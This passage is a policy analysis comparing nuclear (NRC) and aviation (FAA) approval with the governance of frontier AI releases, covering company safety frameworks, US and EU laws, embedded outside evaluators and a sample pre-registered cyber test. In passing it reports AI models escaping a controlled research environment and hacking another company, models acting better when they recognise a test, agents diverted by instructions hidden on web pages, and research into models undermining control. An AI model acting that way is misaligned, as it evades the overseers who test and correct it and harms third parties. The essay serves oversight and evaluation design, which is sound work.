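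Using the upper bound is a good choice because it rewards a company for reducing uncertainty about its design. But operating experience alone can rarely establish the frequencies. If an event has never happened, showing with 95% confidence that its frequency is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 reactor-years, and the lower threshold would take three million. The world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, nearly all of it in water-cooled reactors. The frequencies for a new design will therefore come mainly from models and expert judgment, so calling them "data-backed" overstates the role of data.

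An applicant could also change the result by how it groups events. A leak with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is above the upper threshold, but if the applicant counts leaks in four sections of pipe as separate events, each might fall below it. Reviewers will need to check the grouping as carefully as the frequencies.

### Changes without the NRC's approval

Section 50.59 lets owners change a plant without the NRC's prior approval if the change passes a set of screening questions. Two of the questions are whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or in the likelihood that equipment will malfunction. The July proposal would let owners answer these two with risk estimates. The change would have to increase core damage frequency by less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year and large early release frequency by less than 5 × 10⁻⁸. The plant's total core damage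 frequency would have to stay below 10⁻⁴, and its total large early release frequency below 10⁻⁵.

The replacement pump, which added 4 × 10⁻⁷, would pass this part of the screening. The limit on a single change is half of what Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats as a very small increase, which seems suitably cautious for a change that no regulator reviews. The cap on the total is much looser. Twenty changes, each just under the single-change limit, would add about 10⁻⁵, and the NRC does not normally accept a single change that adds more than that. Our example plant would then be at 3 × 10⁻⁵, still far below the cap.

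The proposal would also let owners change some of their calculation methods without approval. The NRC would instead approve a company's program for checking its models against data and estimating their uncertainty. The 1973 cooling rule, by contrast, fixed the method along with the limit. A good checking program should catch a model that is merely convenient, but the NRC would have to inspect how the program works in practice because it would no longer see every change.

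### Support and warnings

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal "at a high level" in its letter to the NRC's chairman, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It agreed that small and advanced reactors have different risks from large water-cooled ones and endorsed the approach in DG-1464. It even suggested that the NRC might extend simplified quality assurance rules, meant for copies of an existing plant, to the first plant of a design.

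But the committee warned that the breadth and speed of the changes could produce contradictions, and that removing prescriptive requirements might introduce new weaknesses. Several of its comments were quite specific:

- DG-1454 states that a plant complying with Part 50 or Part 52 inherently has adequate defense in depth. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors, whose operating history shaped the rules, but not necessarily for advanced ones.
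- DG-1454 classifies the initiating event, while the method that many advanced reactor developers already use classifies the whole sequence of failures, with different cut-offs. If the sodium leak has a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the emergency shutdown fails once in 1,000 attempts, the sequence has a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The same accident could end up in different categories.
- A new siting rule would relax some requirements for reactors whose worst release would give a dose of less than 25 rem at the site boundary. The guidance did not make clear whether applicants must consider a runaway chain reaction that the reactor fails to shut down, which could be the worst accident for some very small reactors.
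- The guidance on section 50.59 explains the risk numbers in detail but says little about how owners should judge safety margins and defense in depth. The committee wanted the NRC to concentrate on these judgments in its first audits.

The last comment is the most important. An owner can calculate a risk increase to two decimal places, but the calculation leaves out whatever nobody thought to model. Margins and defense in depth protect against what it leaves out. The proposal sets precise limits on the part of the decision that engineers can already calculate and leaves the rest to the owner's judgment.

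The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gave the NRC a list of reforms it wanted in licensing, plant oversight, radiation standards and routine reporting, and the agency has since acted or proposed changes in all of these areas. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes nuclear energy, thought many of the proposed rules would make licensing more efficient. But it also called for "guardrails" and asked the NRC to review its rules as a single system and to publish staff recommendations and the commissioners' votes.

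When Trump signed the order, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that it compromised the NRC's independence and made a serious accident more likely. A September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a question about whether the agency had evaluated the cumulative effect of 27 rulemakings and changes to 71 guidance documents. The advisory committee had raised a similar concern about one of those rulemakings. Checking the changes separately cannot establish their cumulative effect, and Boeing's analysis of the MAX had the same weakness.

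### What the NRC has finished

The comment period on the July proposal closed on 31 August. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the agency expected to post the final rule in December. The rule was still pending at the start of that month, after the executive order's deadline of 23 November had passed.

A second large proposal, from September, was also pending. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, lists its main changes, including more graded earthquake requirements, more flexible control room staffing and less routine reporting. The proposal would also update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing plants, which the backfit rule covers. The public had 30 days to comment after publication.

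The rule on government reactor data became final in October. It lets a company seeking to sell a reactor commercially cite an earlier authorization of the design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. According to the NRC, the applicant must explain how that authorization satisfies the NRC's regulations and address any differences in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) reports that the agency received 136 comment submissions and clarified in response that applicants must still meet every applicable requirement. On 23 November the NRC issued voluntary guidance showing which of its requirements are relevant (Headwaters Wire, *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized*, 2026).

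This rule changes the evidence an applicant may use but not the criteria. It is sensible to a point, because repeating a good test wastes money. The executive order goes further and directs the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments have already addressed. A full list of differences between a demonstration reactor and a commercial one could be long, because the first may run briefly on a remote government site and the second may run for decades near a town.

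In November the NRC also narrowed the advisory committee's role. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a direct final rule, which normally takes effect without a separate proposal unless it attracts significant objections. The rule focuses the committee on novel designs and important safety issues, and its chairman welcomed the change. Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026) gives 17 December as the deadline for comments. New kinds of acceptance criteria ought to qualify as novel, but an application that looks routine could contain one that deserves the committee's attention.

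### Whether an applicant's own criterion is predefined

Under the July proposal, the NRC could approve an applicant's criterion before judging whether the design meets it. This would keep reviewers from moving the limit to suit the result, but it would not stop the applicant from doing so. By the time a company applies, it has usually run its calculations many times and knows which limits its design can meet. If the application includes both the criterion and the analysis, reviewers can also see the results when they consider the criterion.

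A criterion should count as predefined only if its justification does not depend on the applicant's result. The 1973 cladding limits qualify because the AEC based them on laboratory tests of brittleness, not on the temperatures manufacturers had calculated for their plants. A limit that an applicant chose because its reactor stays just below it would not qualify, even if the NRC approved it in advance.

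The NRC could make this easier to enforce by deciding on the criterion separately, before the company submits its final analysis. It already reviews some methods this way, in documents called topical reports, which a company can cite in later applications. It also encourages applicants to discuss alternative criteria before they apply, but a discussion is weaker than a published decision. The FAA's criteria for Joby's air taxi, which the agency opened to public comment, are a better model.

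Once the NRC has approved an alternative, the criterion is predefined in the ordinary sense for the next company that uses it. The NRC has asked for comments on how to make such reuse easier. Reuse would spread the cost of a good alternative, but companies will naturally pick the most lenient one available, so one weak approval could become the standard for many plants. If the NRC later discovered the weakness, the backfit rule would protect owners who had relied on the approval. The agency would have to show that tightening the criterion was worth the cost, unless an exception applied.

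## Who sets the criteria for releasing frontier AI models

Under the NRC's July proposal, a reactor company could write its own acceptance criterion, but the agency would have to approve it. Frontier AI developers write their own criteria and judge whether their models meet them. In the United States and the European Union, they can release a model without a public body's approval.

AI companies set most of the criteria themselves, in safety frameworks that describe dangerous things a model might be able to do and the safeguards it would then need. The main ones are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These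 laws mostly require developers to have a framework and let them choose the limits in it.

| | Who writes the criterion | When | How binding | Who checks | How a company departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Before testing, with frequent revisions | Voluntary | Anthropic, with outside reviewers for some reports | It amends the policy and publishes the marked changes |
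| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Before testing | Voluntary | An internal advisory group, executives and a board committee | It amends the framework, or relaxes safeguards after a rival's release |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | Before testing | Voluntary | An internal governance body | It amends the framework |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, on subjects listed in the code | Before release | The Act is binding, and the code is one way to comply | The European Commission's AI Office | It sends the AI Office an updated framework with reasons, or shows compliance another way |
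| California's SB 53 | The developer | Before release | Binding | The developer, with enforcement by the state attorney general | It publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Before release, from January 2027 | Binding | The developer, a new state office and the attorney general | Much as in California |

### How precise the company thresholds are

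OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches the High biological threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI has to decide how much help is meaningful. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is more quantitative. AI would have to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Nobody could confirm this until months after it began, so OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist.

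OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Executives make the decision, and a board committee oversees them. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state the level of assurance required. Two reviewers who agree on the evidence could therefore disagree about whether it is enough, even if both follow the framework.

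The 2025 version also made the criteria depend partly on competitors. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The argument for the exception for rivals' releases is that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is available, but it may add more if it is cheaper or easier to misuse. The exception also lets the least careful company set the standard for the rest.

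Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its original 2023 policy set required safeguards for each capability level and committed the company to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in February as a "voluntary framework", replaced that commitment with a narrower one to delay if Anthropic is leading the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic recommends for the industry from what it will do alone, which includes publishing regular Risk Reports.

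Anthropic's board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Anthropic keeps old versions online with the changes marked, so outsiders can follow each amendment. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision is reasonable while the tests are improving quickly, but readers can't tell from the marked changes whether a model in development would have failed under the old wording.

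Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. In April 2026, it also introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas. According to ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' published terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the April version as an improvement with a thin new governance section, and notes that the company still relies on its own judgment.

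*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies described who was accountable for their safety policies and how they would update them. Only eight described conditions under which they would halt development.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can use the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

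The code comes closest to requiring predefined acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, a developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer must define other criteria. The developer must also explain how it will use these tiers or other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for uncertainty. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it cannot go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

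Suppose a company tests a model on 20 simulated cyberattacks. It sets one tier at five successes and another at 12, and decides that a model in the upper tier needs stronger safeguards before release. If the model succeeds 11 times, the company should apply the safety margin and treat it as having reached the upper tier, because a user with better instructions might get one more success. But the company chose the threshold of 12 itself, and the code contains no figure that the AI Office can compare it with.

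OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with the EU code and California's law. The framework has risk tiers for the four risks that the code requires every signatory to consider: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also has sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on approving changes to the framework. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond the legal requirements. A developer with two such documents could depart from the voluntary one without necessarily breaking the law.

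SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies the size of the harm but no maximum probability. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a developer risks less by setting vague thresholds than by setting precise ones it might miss.

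The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

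None of these laws requires a public body to approve a model before release. The European Commission has the strongest powers after release. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are more like an airworthiness directive than a type certificate, because the Commission acts on a model already on the market.

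### METR's access to Anthropic

Outside assessors can check some of the companies' judgments. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators access similar to what its employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also pledged to work with outside evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

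METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had occurred and explain which conclusions depended on them, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

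METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that outsiders could not have found. The public report, published in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

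The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but a difference of 0.03 means little when the uncertainty is much larger. A company that reports only whether a result is above or below a threshold can make a narrow margin look wide. It should publish the estimate and its uncertainty range, which would reveal little about how the company trains its models.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

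OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice.
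- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

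The limits on publication also differ. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

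Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce accepts no payment and that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not hear from Transluce about a serious flaw in a model before its release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report and could act on such a finding, but Transluce has no power to stop a release.

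Critics considered this a retreat from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

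The restriction on conversations matters most. Assessors who arrive with a fixed question depend on employees to tell them if it is the wrong one, and an employee with bad news is less likely to share it if the company has to be told. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, but agreed that the terms fell short of what Altman had pledged.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

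On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making some of these arrangements compulsory. The outline has five elements:

- a duty on developers to assess the risks of their models
- tests and audits
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- limits on how fast AI may speed up its own development, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build stronger successors without needing people
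- measures to pace the development of the most advanced models

The government would be able to block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

A waiting period is easier to enforce than a capability threshold because anyone can count the days. The value of the wait depends on what evaluators can examine in that time. The law would also need a definition of "much stronger" that a company could not get around by releasing several smaller improvements.

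The proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asked who would gain most from the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had objected to Amodei's September essay on different grounds. Karpf agreed that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

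Giving the government power to block training partly answers Karpf. The capture objection is harder to dismiss, because a large company can afford audits that might ruin a small one, and a compulsory wait could slow rivals trying to catch up. Congress could limit the burden of audits by exempting smaller developers, as California does. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write the thresholds, but it does not show that developers should keep setting their own.

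Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although the White House might resist. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto by Trump.

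## What frontier AI approval could take from the two systems

Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of a frontier AI law, wants Congress to model it on the FAA. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares current models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He proposes outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. The government could block or reverse a release. He writes that more powerful systems might later resemble weaponizable nuclear material and need tougher rules.

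*Certified Safe* (2024) describes how type certification might apply to an AI model. In its scenario, developers would need a regulator's authorization for any training run above 10²⁶ calculations. During training, the regulator and the developer would write the certification basis and the test plan. The developer would then test the finished model, and the regulator would decide whether to allow its release. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan argue more generally that AI risk management is a young field and can learn from industries that have already become very safe.

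### Whether the comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and develops unpredictably, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, for example by showing which policies would fail. Much of this literature concerns weapons, arms races and treaties, and domestic safety regulation is only one of its four subjects. The difficulty of detecting AI is a serious problem for treaty inspectors, but less so for a regulator reviewing a company's application for approval.

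Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, note that the FAA certifies a particular vehicle against the requirements for its type and has no standard assessment for a "generic" one. They conclude that general tests of a model cannot show that it is safe for a specific job, such as selecting military targets. They also accuse AI companies of misusing the term "safety case". Engineers write a safety case to show that a system meets an existing risk threshold, but Google DeepMind's framework used one to set a target. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965, is more favourable to using such methods on frontier AI. It classes frontier models as safety-critical systems only in some deployment contexts, so both works tie safety to a particular use.

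The objection is strong for a model that will run a hospital system or a weapon, but weaker for catastrophic misuse. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whatever else it can do, and a regulator can test for that ability without examining every other use. For the remaining uses, *Certified Safe* suggests deployment categories with different requirements, like those for aircraft.

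Another objection is that AI is too new for numerical limits. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion among AI developers, officials, and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants pointed out that frontier models keep changing and that there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

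The history supports that reply. The AEC set its cooling criteria in 1973, five years before LOFT's first large-break test with nuclear fuel. By then, however, researchers had crushed enough oxidised tubes to know roughly when cladding turns brittle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities and use them as a proxy for risk. Developers have no comparable experiment that connects a score on a hacking test to the chance of a damaging attack.

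David Sacks warned that AI models would queue for approval, as drivers do at state licensing offices, while China went ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Kahn replied that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules, and that America won the Cold War with strict controls on nuclear material. These examples show that an industry can prosper under regulation, but not that the wait for approval would be short. The finished reactor at Seabrook, for example, waited more than three years for its full-power license.

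AI may also do harm more widely, and before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives more weight to comparisons with pesticides, new chemicals and dangerous germs, because the threat from testing a reactor or an aircraft is usually more localized. Still, the FAA and the NRC require permission before testing as well as before sale. A new aircraft needs an experimental certificate for test flights, and the builder of a test reactor must first file a safety analysis report and a security plan. AI needs a similar rule. A law that applied only at release would not have covered the OpenAI models that, according to Kahn, broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

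### A cyber criterion written before the tests

Suppose a company wants to release a chat model that answers questions and writes code but cannot browse the web or run programs. Testers have found that, without safeguards, its advice would let an unskilled person break into a small company's network. Before the final tests, the company and a regulator agree on criteria for the safeguards, using the same three columns as a reactor's ITAAC.

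| Commitment | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not help people attack computers. | An outside group sends 3,000 different requests, chosen at random from a sealed collection, to the version that customers will use. | Two reviewers, working separately, find no usable help in any answer. |
| The company stops people who keep trying. | Hired attackers use 50 ordinary accounts for four weeks. The monitoring staff do not know which accounts these are. | The company blocks every account before its user obtains a working attack. |
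| Customers get the version that passed. | The regulator compares digital fingerprints (short codes computed from the files) of the model and safeguards in service with those of the tested version. | The fingerprints match at release and in later spot checks. |

The middle column is there because the Boeing 787's battery conditions prohibited the right failure but did not specify how to test for it. The regulator should define "usable help" with sample answers before the tests, or the company can argue afterwards that each answer that counts against it was useless. The regulator also needs to justify the number 3,000 without relying on how well this model scores.

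### What clean test runs can support

If 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, the 3/p result supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how many people attempt an attack. The last column of the table assumes a million attack requests a year.

| Clean runs | Failure rate is below about | Usable answers that rate would allow in a year |
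|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

An AI company could run three million automated tests, far more than flight testing could. But the result holds only for requests like those in the test, and only if the runs are independent. Thirty requests sent 100 times each make 3,000 runs but are still a sample of 30 requests, so they show only that the model probably fails on fewer than one in ten of the requests in the collection.

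Published results often do not fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several developers' claims and finds that an OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. A Google result counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. A failure rate reported only as "0%" is even less informative, because it could mean no failures in ten runs or a few in several thousand, rounded down.

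Repeating a request is still worthwhile because a model can answer it differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at the setting that makes a model's output least random. If a request fails that often, three tries in a row will produce no failures 84% of the time.

Real attackers also keep trying. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. The test with hired attackers is meant to cover this, but blocking all 50 accounts supports only the claim that the company misses fewer than about 6% of such people.

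If the model gives even one usable answer, the company should correct the model and test it on 3,000 new requests. Passing the old ones might show only that the model had learned those particular requests.

### A late change in the model's tools

Six weeks before release, the company decides to let the model browse the web, run programs and work unattended for hours. The model has not changed, but with these tools it can attack a computer directly, whereas before a person had to carry out its advice. An attack also no longer requires a malicious user, because instructions hidden on a web page could divert the model from a legitimate task. The hazard assessment therefore needs a new failure condition, in which the model breaks into a third party's computer.

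Boeing kept the old hazard grade when it gave MCAS about four times as much control over the tail. The AI company could make the same mistake if it used its 3,000 clean answers, all from single exchanges, to justify letting the model carry out multi-step tasks. If each step of a task carries an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful action, a 200-step task has an 18% chance of at least one.

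The regulator should therefore add a test of long, unattended tasks on a closed imitation of the internet, and fix the scoring method beforehand. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work (scaffolds), found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect on safety. The study set a margin of two percentage points for treating two arrangements as equivalent. That may be reasonable for comparing average behaviour, but it is 20 times the one-in-1,000 limit in the example.

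The company might call the tools a minor feature, so the rules should list what reopens an assessment: new tools, wider permissions, longer unattended work or weaker safeguards. These triggers should apply whatever the existing hazard grade. A legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) released with Amodei's June essay would similarly have developers publish new test results when they add a major capability or release a comparable model under "materially weaker safeguards". A company can dispute whether safeguards are "materially" weaker more easily than whether it has added a web browser.

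### Obstacles and replies

Nobody has a settled list of the ways a frontier model can fail. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and found no definition of "severe risk" and no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. The government's AI testing centre would develop these methods later with the companies it was measuring.

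An aviation engineer could reply that a functional hazard assessment begins with what the system does, not with a complete list of accidents, and that a regulator can list a model's tools and permissions. This reply works better for a model's own actions than for its advice, which people may use in ways nobody foresaw.

Tests also reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model. *Certified Safe* cites chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning. When researchers introduced the technique, it immediately improved the results of sufficiently capable existing models. Developers can allow for such surprises with a "safety buffer", meaning safeguards strong enough for abilities somewhat beyond what they expect. A regulator could also reopen an approval when a new technique appeared, much as the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, but it could not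 recall a model that people had already downloaded.

Unlike a valve under inspection, an AI model might behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. The nearest precedent in aviation is Boeing's simulator testing, in which pilots did not face the other warnings that a real sensor failure would cause. Testers can make an AI test look like ordinary work, but they cannot be sure that the model won't recognise it as a test.

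AI regulators should borrow the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A regulator would assume that training had failed to make the model behave well, and ask what else would prevent a disaster, such as limited permissions or a separate monitoring system. A monitor built from the same model could fail for the same reason, just as ice can block two identical sensors.

The pace of AI releases is a practical problem. *Certified Safe* assumed in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years. They now do so within months, while the FAA took more than five years to settle its criteria for Joby's air taxi. A regulator could save time by writing the certification basis during training and concentrating on what had changed since an earlier model. The FAA did much the same with the 737 MAX, which is a reason to compare each new model with the last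 one that had a full assessment, even if several came in between. Otherwise a series of small changes could add up to a very different product that nobody had examined as a whole.

Finally, developers write their own criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer zero on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and found no evidence that it had consulted the public or regulators about this. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) argues that company frameworks almost never address the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. MIRI, a research institute, thinks that creating superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster.

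In the companies' defence, reactor and aircraft manufacturers also propose some of their own criteria, because they know their products best, but a regulator has to accept those criteria. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk and that other people decide how much of it to accept.

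### Parts that companies could use now

A written basis agreed before testing is the easiest part to transfer because it requires no new science. Researchers in other fields already register their plans before collecting data to stop themselves from reinterpreting the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls this practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the harms, the failure rate a test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule before any release decision. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, asks whether the designers publicly registered their plan before building the test. A company worried about revealing its test questions could deposit them with an outside body.

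Reopening the assessment when a model gains new capabilities is almost as easy. The company knows when it adds a tool, and it can adapt many of its earlier tests. The main difficulty is commercial, because the change may come close to the release date, when customers are waiting.

AI approval could next adopt closing tests that are fixed in the approval itself. These should cost less than a reactor's because every copy of a model is identical, so there is no construction to inspect. But AI companies can change a model's instructions, filters and tools at any time, so someone has to keep checking after release. The tests also need questions that the developer has not seen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies hold such questions under controlled access.

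Conservative calculation rules transfer only in part. For misuse, the pessimistic assumptions are fairly clear: the attacker is skilled, has many accounts and needs only one success, and reviewers count doubtful answers as failures. For loss of control, it is much harder to know which assumptions err on the safe side, a problem the AEC also had with the flow factor in its interim cooling models. Until researchers understand loss of control better, a regulator would do more good by requiring independent barriers than by prescribing a calculation.

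### Parts that need agreed methods or an outside authority

Developers cannot be required to list and justify every difference from standard methods until those methods exist. The AEC created its review plan by having senior reviewers write down what they already did. AI evaluators could do the same, but their practice is less uniform. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many organisations judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to some baseline, and that developers choose different baselines. In the meantime, each developer could list how its tests of a new model differ from its tests of the previous one, which would at least reveal whether a test had become easier.

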